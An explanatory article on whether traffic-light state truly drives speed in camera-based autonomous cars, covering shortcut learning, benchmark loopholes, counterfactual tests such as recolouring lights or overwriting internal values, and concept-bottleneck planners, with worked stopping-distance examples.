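# Traffic-light state as an explanation of speed control in vision-based autonomous driving

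## What does it mean to explain a car's speed by a traffic light?

In vision-based autonomous driving, software controls a car mainly from camera images. The software turns the images into a plan, which is a short future path with speeds, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Between the images and the plan, the software may produce human-readable facts, called intermediate concepts, such as "the light for my lane is red" or "a cyclist is on the right". When an engineer, a passenger or a crash investigator asks why a car slowed down, an intermediate concept such as "the light was red" seems a natural answer. Whether that answer is correct depends on how the software arrived at its plan, which is often hard to find out.

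### One car, one red light

Take a car travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h, or 27 mph) with 25 m left to the stop line of a red light. Under a constant deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* comes to rest over a distance *d* when v² = 2ad. The braking it needs is therefore

a = v²/2d = 12²/(2 × 25) = 2.88 m/s²,

or about 2.9 m/s², and the stop takes a little over four seconds. This is firm but ordinary braking. When the Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) works out how long a yellow light should last, it assumes 10 feet per second squared, about 3.05 m/s².

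The formula covers only the distance travelled while braking. A traffic-engineering text from the University of Idaho adds the distance a driver covers while reacting, giving a minimum stopping distance of vδ + v²/2a, where δ is the reaction time. With Arizona's figures, including a reaction time of one second, this is about 36 m. A person who first noticed the red light at 25 m could therefore not stop comfortably, but the car in the scene can if it starts braking at once. If it holds its speed for one more second, it has 13 m left and must brake at about 5.5 m/s².

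A plan for this stop might list the car's position at one-second intervals as 10.6, 18.2, 23.0 and 25.0 m, with the car almost stopped at the last point. If the light had been green, the positions might have been 12, 24, 36 and 48 m. Both sets of points lie on the same line down the middle of the lane, and the colour of the light affects only their spacing. The two plans differ by 1.4 m after one second and by 13 m after three.

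The chain runs from a red light in the image, to the concept (red, for this lane, stop line at 25 m), to a plan with shrinking gaps, to braking. The step from concept to plan can be very simple. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) describes a controller that places an imaginary stationary vehicle of zero length at the stop line when the light turns red and removes it when the light turns green. At a red light, the car slows as it would behind a stalled car, and training needs no separate reward for stopping at lights.

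### Where the concept can sit

In that controller the concept has an obvious address. Other driving systems differ a great deal on this point.

The older design is modular. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into perception, localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control. Here "red, my lane" is a value that the perception module passes to the planning module. An engineer can log this value and overwrite it to see what the planner does. The weakness is that errors pass from one module to the next, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. If perception misses the red light, a planner that receives only perception's summary has little chance of correcting the error.

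An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data to a plan or to controls. It learns by imitating recorded driving or by trial and error, and its designers don't have to define a traffic light. It may still learn to stop at red lights because the drivers in the recordings did. The network's internal activations can then contain a pattern that represents the light's state, even though nobody designed it. Designers can also add an output, trained on labelled lights, that reports the colour alongside the plan. This output is easy to read but is little evidence that the plan depends on the colour, since the network may compute the two separately. A stricter design, the concept bottleneck, computes the plan only from named concepts.

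Models of this kind are still being developed. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents one with no language component, trained partly to predict its own internal representation of future camera images. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) objects that end-to-end models without language offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning. This is a fair description of the models' outputs, but researchers can still examine their activations.

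Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are end-to-end models built on a language model, so they can write about the scene as well as plan. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the camera images, any instructions and the car's own motion, F is the vision-language backbone that processes them, and H turns the result into an action. In some designs one model does everything, while in others a slower language model guides a separate, faster planner. In both, the concept can appear as a sentence, such as "the light is red, so I will stop", which is its most readable form. But the sentence and the plan may both come from F without the plan depending on the sentence.

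According to *AutoE2E*, VLAs generally need more computing power than a car carries, and developers almost always respond by training a smaller "student" model to copy a large "teacher". A reason written by the teacher is then weak evidence about the student that drives the car.

### What counts as the state of a traffic light

Traffic-light state means the colour or condition of a signal and whether that signal applies to the car's own lane. *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou et al., 2026), a set of human annotations of real driving clips, describes this state for each signal head, which is a single cluster of lamps. One structure may carry several heads. For each head, the annotators record, moment by moment, a colour (red, yellow, green or other), a shape (round or an arrow) and a mode (fixed, flashing or off). They also record which lanes the head governs. This matters because one head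 may show a green arrow for the left-turn lane while its neighbour shows red for everyone else, so a detector can correctly find a red light that gives the left-turning car no reason to brake.

The light's state can explain a car's speed only when combined with the distance to the stop line. Stopping for the red light requires a deceleration of 2.9 m/s² from 25 m away, but only 0.7 m/s² from 100 m, which is hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. Where there is no painted line, the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's text of the US signal manual, puts the stopping point before the near crosswalk, or before the intersection if there is no crosswalk.

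Yellow is the hardest of the ordinary colours. In the Wisconsin text, it warns that the green is ending and should last between three and six seconds. Suppose the light in the scene turns yellow when the car is 25 m away, instead of already being red. The car can stop if it brakes immediately, or it can carry on, since at 12 m/s it reaches the line in 2.1 seconds. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) gives formal conditions for both choices. Stopping requires a braking distance no longer than the distance to the line. Going requires the car to arrive before the yellow ends and to leave the intersection before the short all-red phase that follows is over. If the intersection is 20 m across, the car needs 3.75 seconds to reach the far side (ignoring its own length), which just fits into three seconds of yellow and one of all-red.

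The rules for yellow lights also vary by state. *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023) found that 39 US states let a car enter on yellow and still be in the intersection when the light turns red. Ten more allow this only if the car cannot stop safely. West Virginia also requires the car to clear the intersection before the yellow ends, which the car in the example could not do with a three-second yellow. "The light was yellow" therefore explains very little without the speed, the distance and the jurisdiction. The *CASCADE* annotators answer three extra questions for every yellow light: whether it lies on the car's path, whether the car was already in the intersection, and whether the car could have cleared it safely.

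Other cases are awkward for different reasons:

- **Turns on red.** The Wisconsin text lets a driver facing a steady round red turn right after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. A steady red arrow carries no such permission. A car creeping forward under a red light may be obeying it.
- **Flashing lights.** Flashing red works like a stop sign, and flashing yellow permits a driver to go ahead with caution. A single camera frame cannot separate a flashing lamp from a steady one, and may catch it unlit.
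- **Dark lights.** In Washington State a signal showing no colour is legally an all-way stop, under the Washington State Legislature's *Nonfunctioning signal lights* (1999).
- **Hidden lights.** A truck may block the view of a signal that is working normally. The right value is then "unknown", which is different from dark, because other drivers can still see a colour and will act on it.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, during which the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. For a car waiting in that backlog, the state of the light only partly explains why it stood still, because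 it was also held up by the backlog itself, which no camera image would show.

### Why the light makes a good test case

Despite these exceptions, a traffic light is simpler than most things a car must react to. It has only a few possible states, whereas there is no obvious way to list a pedestrian's possible next moves. Traffic law also links each state to an action, so a tester who changes the light from green to red knows in advance which way the plan should change.

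A traffic light also affects speed but has little effect on steering. Some driving models express their plan as two curves over time, one for speed and one for the curvature of the path. On a straight approach, a red light should bring speed down to zero and leave curvature unchanged. Curvature depends on the lane's geometry and the car's route. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2023) explains a simulated car's turns with reasons like "Because the road is bending to the left." Unlike a traffic light, a bend has no short list of possible values and can't be switched off.

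The separation is not perfect, and the light is seldom the only cue. In one *CASCADE* clip, a car changes lanes because of a row of traffic cones and then slows for another car that has stopped at a red light. The stopped car is the direct reason for the braking, and the light is an indirect one. Red lights in recorded traffic often come with queues and glowing brake lamps, so a model may learn to brake for those instead. A cue that accompanies the right action in the training data without being the reason for it is called a shortcut. Yellow is also fairly scarce, making up 213 of the 1,631 signal-state segments that Schmalfuss and colleagues recorded.

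### Open loop, closed loop and the places where tests happen

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In open loop, they score the model's plan against a recording. If the plan doesn't account for a red light, it is far from the recorded one, but the next image still comes from the recording, in which the car slows properly. In closed loop, the model drives. If it brakes a second late, the next images show the stop line 13 m away, and it has to plan from there.

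CARLA is a driving simulator with towns, traffic and working signals, and it is the usual setting for closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation. Each red light the model runs multiplies its score for that route by 0.70. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive also supplies the true state of every light and the area of road where it applies, which makes the benchmark convenient for training and checking concepts.

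The remaining names refer to datasets and benchmarks based on recordings of real driving. nuScenes is a collection of city scenes used in much of the early open-loop work on end-to-end models. nuPlan is a larger set of recordings made for planning research. NAVSIM, which derives from nuPlan, scores short plans for collisions, progress, comfort and similar qualities. Hu and colleagues call it closed-loop in one place and open-loop in another. Open-loop is the better label, because the model plans once and receives no new images afterwards. PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's collection of about 300,000 driving clips and the source of the *CASCADE* scenes.

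Whether a car ran a red light depends on how the violation is defined. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on a model that learned in its training environment never to cross a stop line while the light was red, but was still penalised for red-light violations in CARLA. The researchers inspected 110 of these violations by hand and estimated that in around 84% of them, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the intersection at that moment, which is a different rule from the one the model had learned.

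### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person looking at the scene, and faithful if it identifies what produced the output.

In the 12 m/s scene, "slowing because the light is red" faithfully explains the behavior of the controller with the imaginary vehicle. The value "red" put that obstacle at the stop line, and without it the car would not have slowed for the light. The explanation would still be faithful if the camera had mistaken a red shop sign for a signal. It would describe the street incorrectly but still identify why the car slowed, which is more useful to someone looking for the fault than a correct description of the street.

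The 2023 system by Atakishiyev and colleagues shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In CARLA, they trained a driving agent that acts on numbers from the simulator: its speed, its sideways distance from the lane and its heading angle. They then trained a second network to explain from an image why the car was turning, using 250 camera frames, each with a question and a human-written answer. "Because the road is bending to the left" may well fit the frame, and can even point towards the right cause, because a bend also affects the numbers the agent uses. But the second network has no access to the agent's workings and would give the same answer for the same image if a different agent were driving.

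*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines something in the scene as an active cause if removing it over the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. In its example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk and a parked vehicle. The light is an active cause. The pedestrian is "dormant", because stepping into the road would make a difference, and the parked vehicle is a "distractor". Removal is a slightly clumsy test for a traffic light, because an intersection without a signal has rules of its own. A simple intervention that changes the light's colour and holds everything else fixed is a cleaner test.

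Human labels cannot replace such a test. Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the causal links in *CASCADE* are expert judgements about recorded drives, made without any intervention. The links record the reason a careful observer would give, and a model's explanation can match that reason on every clip while its plan depends on something else. Hu and colleagues similarly call the reasons that VLAs produce "generated artifacts" and not faithful reflections of the underlying causes. For example, "slowing for the red light" fits the video equally well whether the model braked for the light or for the car in front.

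## How can one test whether the light's colour really sets the speed?

A driving model can stop at most red lights without using their colour. It may stop because a car ahead is already waiting, or because cross traffic is moving through the intersection. In a recording, it may also use the car's own speed, which is usually already falling near the stop line because the human driver saw the light earlier and began to brake.

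The car's falling speed can be enough for a model to plan a stop at the line. Suppose the driver of the car travelling at 12 m/s with 25 m to go has just begun to brake at 2.88 m/s². A model that receives the speed and acceleration but no image can simply continue the braking. After four seconds, its planned speed is 12 − 4 × 2.88, or about 0.5 m/s, and the car has covered 25 m. The model has planned an almost perfect stop at the line, although it received neither the light's colour nor the line's position.

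### Learning the wrong cause

Models pick up such shortcuts through imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce what the recorded driver did. Any cue that accompanies braking helps the network reproduce the braking.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two networks learn from the same drives, but one has the dashboard masked. The network with the dashboard in view learns to brake when the lamp is on. This fits the recordings well, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, but it fails on the road because the lamp stays off until the network itself brakes. The masked network has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

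*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in this example as a hidden confounder, meaning that it influences both the braking and the lamp and so makes them occur together. Similarly, a red light at an intersection stops both the car ahead and the recorded driver, so a stopped car and a braking driver appear together even when the driver was watching only the light.

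The dashboard lamp is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from a realistic driving game. A network given the car's past path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it, with a prediction error (perplexity) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the two networks drove, the one given the past path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, so choosing between them by their prediction error on recordings would have meant choosing the worse driver.

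Their proposed remedy uses interventions. They train a single network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then test different subsets by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. The subset that works best indicates which inputs are real causes.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the problem that involves traffic lights. At almost every recorded moment when a car is stopped at a red light, it stays stopped in the next moment too. A network can therefore learn that low speed means no acceleration, and then fail to restart, which they called the inertia problem. In the CARLA simulator, they counted the failed drives in which the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures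 grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100.

Removing the speed input creates another problem, because the model needs the car's current speed to choose between accelerating and braking. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no other traffic, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart. A car that waits at a red light because it is already standing still would also wait at a green one. A tester who counts only stops at red would wrongly record that car as obeying the light.

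### High scores without seeing the light

Open-loop tests especially overrate models that rely on the car's own motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and route command, but no images. On nuScenes, its plans differed from the recorded path by 0.35 m on average. The difference was 0.37 m for VAD, a full end-to-end model with cameras, when it also received the car's motion. The small network does well partly because about 74% of the nuScenes data is straight-ahead driving, where keeping the current speed is often good enough.

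Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs one at a time. Blank camera images destroyed its ability to detect objects but raised its planning error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reported to the model, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m. A reported speed of 100 m/s (360 km/h) raised it to 208 m, but this result is less informative than the one for the halved speed, which is a realistic input. No car in the recordings travels at 360 km/h, so the model had no chance to learn what to do.

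The designers of NAVSIM tried to close this loophole by filtering out easy scenes and no longer scoring plans by their distance from the recorded path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) showed that much of it remains. The researchers replaced the scene view of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored representations from earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These can hold the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the current colour of the light. The altered planner scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, against 93.7 for the original.

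The second version of NAVSIM scores compliance with traffic lights separately, in two stages. The planner without a current view scored 100 and 98.7, while the original planner scored 99.8 and 98.3. Even a rule that keeps the car at its current speed scored 99.3 and 98.1, presumably because few scenes give a car much chance to run a red light in the few seconds tested. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which their planner had stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk. In most of them, the speed and acceleration it received at the start already showed the car braking.

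The planner without a current view falls behind when it has to drive. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in RealEngine, a simulator built from real recordings, it matched the original DrivoR in open loop, scoring 87.1 against 86.6. In closed loop it scored 72.3 against 88.2, because after the first step it no longer had a human driver's speed to copy. On Bench2Drive, where each scenario begins with the car standing still, its driving score was 34.7 against 61.0. These results mean that a near-perfect compliance score in NAVSIM is poor evidence that a model uses traffic lights, though they don't prove that the original DrivoR ignores them.

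An improvement in score can be just as hard to interpret. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes additions to a VLA that are meant to ground it in traffic rules and emphasise certain driving behaviours. They lowered its average error from 0.729 to 0.657 in scenes with traffic lights, and by almost the same amount, from 0.695 to 0.624, in scenes without any. The improvement in scenes with lights may therefore not come from better handling of the lights.

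### Three separate questions

If a model drives through a red light, or stops at one for the wrong reason, there are three things to find out:

1. Do the model's internal activations contain the light's colour?
2. Can the planner produce a stop?
3. Does the plan change when only the colour changes?

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions for obstacles in the road, using the terms availability, action-side sufficiency and action authority. It reports a model whose activations clearly encoded an obstacle but whose planned path still hit it.

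To test whether the light's colour is available to the network, a tester can train a linear probe to tell red from green using the network's activations. The training scenes need to be chosen carefully, because stopped cars accompany red lights in ordinary recordings and the probe may learn to detect the cars instead. If the probe fails, that doesn't prove the colour is missing, since the network may represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

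To check sufficiency, the tester gives the planner another reason to stop, such as a stationary car. Cercola and colleagues do this more directly by adding a safety constraint while the model generates its plan. If the planner then brakes properly, something other than an inability to brake caused its earlier failure.

Action authority is the question that bears directly on whether "the light was red" explains the car's speed. Adapted to a traffic light, the measure is

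Δ(e) = D(P(red, e), P(green, e)).

Here P(red, e) is the model's plan for a scene with a red light and ego history e, and P(green, e) is its plan when only the light is changed to green, with the other cars, the route and the ego history held fixed. D measures the distance between the two plans. For speed, a convenient choice is the planned speed under green minus the planned speed under red at some later moment. If a car travelling at 12 m/s would hold its speed at a green light but brake to a stop at a red one, and its planned speed under red is 0.5 m/s after four seconds, the difference at that moment is 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 m/s.

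If changing only the light's colour turns a plan to drive on into a plan to stop, the model must have registered the colour, used it in planning, and been able to stop. An unchanged plan, however, does not show that the model missed the colour or cannot stop. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA called ReCogDrive barely reacted to people and cars inserted in its path. They then retrained only the part of the model that produces its plans, using scenes with inserted obstacles, and it learned to brake hard. Since the rest of the network was unchanged, enough information about the obstacles must already have been reaching the planner.

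If Δ is a plain distance, it has no direction, so a plan that speeds up at a red light would count as a response. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. It compared the plans of six models with a pedestrian present and with the pedestrian edited out. Among the 121 cases in which the plan moved noticeably, the pedestrian's presence led the car to keep a greater distance in 43 and a smaller one in 42. Some models also draw their plans partly at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. To account for this, a tester can reuse the same random numbers for both colours or compare many plans for each.

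The choice of ego history matters just as much. If e shows a car already braking firmly, a model may plan to stop under either colour, and Δ will be near zero even if the model would have responded to the light a second earlier. Yang and colleagues faced a related problem because most of the cars in their recordings were stationary and had no reason to change their plans. They reran each scene with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s. This gave 787 cases in which a plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the person, but seeing the pedestrian led to real avoidance in only 15 of them (1.9%). A suitable ego history for a traffic-light test shows a car approaching at steady speed, still far enough away to stop.

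### A constructed example

Ordinary driving records alone can't supply Δ, as an example with invented figures shows. A planner drives through 200 scenes at the same distance from the stop line, about 25 m, and a tester records the speed it plans for four seconds ahead. A stopped car is waiting ahead in 90 of the 100 scenes with a red light, but in only 10 of the 100 with a green light. The table also gives the speeds that a planner obeying the light would choose.

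| Scene | Number of scenes | Planner under test (m/s) | Compliant planner (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red, stopped car ahead | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Green, stopped car ahead | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, clear road | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Green, clear road | 90 | 12 | 12 |

The planner under test has an average planned speed of (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 10)/100 = 1.45 m/s at red and (10 × 1 + 90 × 12)/100 = 10.9 m/s at green. The raw difference of 9.45 m/s makes the planner look highly responsive to the colour.

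Most of that difference comes from the stopped cars. With a stopped car ahead, changing the light from red to green raises the planned speed by only 0.5 m/s. On a clear road, it raises it by 2 m/s. Half of all the scenes have a stopped car, so the effect of colour adjusted for the stopped car is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 m/s.

The same method gives an effect of 10.25 m/s for the stopped car, about eight times the effect of the light's colour. This planner brakes for cars and responds little to lights, yet it slows almost to a stop in 90 of the 100 red scenes.

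The compliant planner has a raw difference of 10.4 m/s, less than 1 m/s more than the planner under test, but its adjusted effect is 6 m/s, nearly five times that of the planner under test. Even a compliant planner should show little effect of colour behind a stopped car, because it has to avoid the car even when the light is green. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenes, and it is better to report each row. The shortcut is visible in the row for a red light and a clear road, where the compliant planner stops and the planner under test continues at 10 m/s. The distance to the stop line must be the same throughout this comparison. If the line were 100 m away, a car braking just hard enough to stop there would still be doing about 9 m/s after four seconds, so a speed near 10 m/s would not be unusual.

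*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* tested LMDrive, a driving model that takes language instructions, alone at a constant red light in simulation. Starting from a standstill, LMDrive drove through the intersection. Starting at 4 m/s, it also ran the light, and it turned right when its route went straight on. With no other cars in the way, its failure to stop was clear. One would still need a matching run under green to tell whether the colour affected its speed.

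Adjusting for the stopped car works in the example because nothing else differs between the scenes. In real recordings, cross traffic and the car's own earlier braking also vary with the colour, so a tester would have to adjust for them too. Each adjustment divides the scenes further, and ten with a red light and a clear road soon become two or three. Chembu and colleagues use a traffic light to distinguish three kinds of question. Whether cars tend to proceed at green is a question of association, which recordings can answer. What would happen if the light turned red is a question about an intervention. Whether a car that proceeded would have done so at red is a counterfactual question, the kind a crash investigator might ask. Asking the model such questions in words cannot replace a test, since Chembu and colleagues found no statistical correlation across models between correct causal answers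 and accurate trajectories.

### Changing the light in a simulator

A tester can change the colour at several points between the street and the car's plan, and each gives a different kind of evidence. The most complete change is to the light itself, which the tester can set to red or green in a simulator such as CARLA. The simulator then redraws the scene, including every signal head and camera view. If the car stops under one colour and drives on under the other, the colour caused the difference in its actual speed, at least in that simulator.

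The light's colour may have changed the car's speed indirectly. Simulated drivers can obey the signal too, so switching it to red may stop the car ahead and set the cross traffic moving, and the model might then brake for those vehicles. Freezing the other vehicles avoids this, as does comparing only the first plans, made before anything has had time to move. After the first second or so, the car's own speed also differs between the two runs, so later plans reflect both the colour and the car's own altered motion history. The first plan is therefore cleaner for testing Δ, although the combined effect may be what matters in a safety test.

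Models trained on real images may also behave differently on computer-generated images. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided CARLA for this reason. Simulators built from real recordings look more natural, but few have working traffic lights. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that HUGSIM has no traffic-light state and that AlpaSim maps traffic lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes.

### Editing a photograph

A tester can edit a photograph of a real street to change only the signal, then run the model on both versions and compare the plans. If the plans differ, and the edit changed nothing else that matters, the model's plan depends on the colour in a real scene. But the test is open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have corrected a bad plan half a second later.

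Theodoridis and colleagues set a high standard for building pairs of scenes that differ in only one object. They draw a pedestrian or car into real scenes, placing it consistently in every camera view and past frame that the model receives, and change only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The model plans once with the obstacle and once without it, and both plans are scored in the edited scene. The plan made without the obstacle shows what would have happened had the model ignored it. For a traffic light, this would mean checking which of the "green" and "red" plans crosses the line when the light is red. Theodoridis and colleagues also report how often the two plans are practically identical, which separates a model that reacts too weakly from one that doesn't react. All six models they tested reacted weakly, and in the best case 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

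Recolouring a light can make a scene unrealistic, even though it seems easier than inserting a pedestrian. On a vertical signal, red is the top lamp and green the bottom one, so painting the bottom lamp red creates a signal absent from the model's training data. All the signal heads for the lane must also show the same colour. If the model receives several frames and the edit changes only the latest, the light appears to change from green to red without a yellow. The glow of the old colour may also remain on a wet road. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rejected edited scenes for faults of this type, such as a removed vehicle whose red taillight glare was still visible.

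General-purpose image editors may change more than the tester intends. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares several of them on the brake lights and indicators of other cars. They often altered the car's body, and every editor was worse at switching lights off than on. The paper also presents a more precise method, which changes less than 0.2% of the body. Showing vehicle lights rather than omitting them shifted the path driven by Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's VLA, by more than 10 cm in 24% of 288 scenarios. So small lamps can affect driving, but these were car lights rather than traffic lights, and the measure doesn't separate speed from steering.

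Yang and colleagues show how to check for accidental effects of image editing. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5% of the images from which they had removed the person, so most removals had worked. They also pasted patches of artificial background onto empty road and found that editing traces alone could account for 5–17% of the removal effect. Darkening and tinting the whole image to resemble night should have had no effect on the plan. Most worryingly, it moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did, typically two to four times as far. One model, DiffusionDrive, planned to drive 37% faster.

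A red-green edit that also darkens part of the image could change the speed for reasons unrelated to the signal. To check for this, the tester can make a control edit of similar size that doesn't change the meaning of the scene, such as recolouring a shop sign. If the light's colour sets the speed, changing it should have a clearly larger effect than the control edit. If the plan doesn't change at all, the tester should also check that a detector reads the new colour correctly, because the edit may have failed.

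### Overwriting an internal value

Some planners receive the light's colour as an explicit value, which a tester can overwrite without changing the image. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one such planner, built at Baidu, that combines camera and laser-scanner data with facts supplied directly by CARLA, including the traffic light's state. The researchers set its inputs to zero one at a time and measured how well the car drove. Zeroing the map, the stop signs or the obstacles made no significant difference, while zeroing the features computed from the cameras and laser scanner made the driving much worse. Switching the traffic-light value from green to red would be a more direct test of the light's effect. If the car then brakes before the stop line, the planner uses the value, although a camera-based detector could still supply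 the wrong one.

Overwriting the value also creates a contradiction, since the camera still shows a green light. If the plan hardly changes, the planner may be ignoring the colour, or it may be getting the colour from the image instead. Removing the value can also mislead, because a planner that has always received a colour may behave oddly without one. Li and colleagues randomly hid some inputs during training, which makes a missing value less unusual for the model.

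Most end-to-end models have no variable labelled as the light's colour, so a tester must first find a pattern in the activations that seems to represent it and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. If the car slows, the pattern affects speed, but a pattern labelled "red light" may actually respond to a car ahead. A very large change can also push the activations into a state that no real image would produce, and the plan may then fail for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction gives a useful comparison.

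### Rewriting the reason

If a VLA writes a reason before it plans, the tester can replace "the light is red, so I will stop" with "the light is green, so I will continue" and let the model finish, keeping the images and ego history the same. If the plan changes to match, it depends on the written reason.

Any change of wording may disturb the plan a little, even when the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also feed the model a paraphrase of its original reason and subtract the effect:

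effect of meaning = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrase, original).

In a hypothetical example, changing "red" to "green" in a sentence moves the plan by 0.6 m, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning moves it by 0.5 m, so only 0.1 m is due to the meaning. Manalu and colleagues found that changes of meaning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras.

The light's colour may matter to the model even if changing the colour word in its written reason has little effect on the speed, because the planner may respond directly to the light in the camera images. If changing the light in the image makes the car stop but changing the word has no effect, the colour sets the speed without going through the written reason.

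## What happens when speed must be computed from named concepts?

A designer can prevent such bypasses by building a model that computes speed only from named concepts. One stage turns the images into values such as "red light: yes" and "car ahead: 18 m". A second stage, which never receives the images, turns those values into speed and steering. If the car brakes, at least one of those values caused it to. The drawbacks are that anything missing from the list of concepts can't influence the driving, and that a value may encode more information than its name suggests.

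### Driving from a short list

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, built an early system of this kind. Their network reduces each camera image to 13 numbers, which they call affordance indicators because they describe what the road allows the car to do. The numbers are the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and to cars ahead. A short hand-written program then chooses the steering and speed. On an open road it aims for 72 km/h, and slows for bends. Behind another car at distance ℓ, it aims for

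v = v_max (1 − exp(−cℓ/v_max − d)),

where v_max is the highest allowed speed and c and d are constants set by calibration. The target speed falls as the gap closes.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 484,815 images from 12 hours of human driving in a racing game. It then drove on unfamiliar tracks without collisions, whereas a network that mapped images directly to steering often hit the car in front. But the game had only highway-style driving and no traffic lights.

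Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, brought the approach to city streets in the CARLA simulator. Their network receives video from one front camera and a navigation command (left, right or straight), and predicts six quantities:

| Quantity | Possible values | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | true, false | braking |
| Hazard stop (obstacle just ahead) | true, false | emergency braking |
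| Speed sign | none, 30, 60, 90 km/h | speed limit |
| Distance to vehicle ahead | 0 to 50 m | following speed |
| Angle to the road | −π to π | steering |
| Distance from the centreline | −2 to 2 m | steering |

The speed controller checks conditions in a fixed order of priority. If the network's predicted probability of a hazard stop is above 0.7, the car brakes fully. Otherwise, if the probability of a red light is above 0.9, the controller cuts the throttle and sets the brake to 0.2 × v/30, where v is the speed in km/h and 1 is full braking. This is a fifth of full braking at 30 km/h, and it decreases as the car slows. If neither condition is met, the controller brakes when the car is more than 15 km/h over the limit, follows a car ahead using a formula like the one in *DeepDriving*, or cruises at the limit. The steering formula doesn't use the red-light prediction, so a predicted red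 light can affect steering only by changing the car's speed.

"The red-light flag was on" is therefore a faithful explanation of this car's braking, though the flag's meaning is less obvious. The training labels set it to true when a red light stands inside a box to the right of the car, 7.4 to 14 m ahead of the front axle. This box replaces both the lane assignment and the distance to the stop line, neither of which is on the list. The flag also has no separate value for yellow.

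This definition limits the speed at which the flag is useful. For the car in the running example, 25 m from the line at 12 m/s, the flag should still be false. If the signal stands level with the stop line, the flag becomes true at 14 m and false again at 7.4 m. Stopping within those 6.6 m would require a deceleration of about 10.9 m/s² (12²/(2 × 6.6)), which is more than most cars can achieve. At 20 km/h, the cruising speed in the paper's main comparison, 2.3 m/s² is enough.

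The network predicted the flag well, with an intersection over union of 93.95% between its predictions and the true labels, compared with 92.41% for the best single-frame version. Sauer and colleagues say that the 0.9 threshold reduced false alarms while still letting the car stop reliably, but they don't count the red lights it ran. Their table of infractions covers driving in the wrong lane or on the sidewalk and several kinds of collision, and the competing systems ignored red lights. In an unfamiliar town with traffic, the car completed 64% of its drives, compared with 38% for the best competitor. The six quantities were clearly enough for comparatively good driving, but the results provide little evidence of how well the car obeyed lights.

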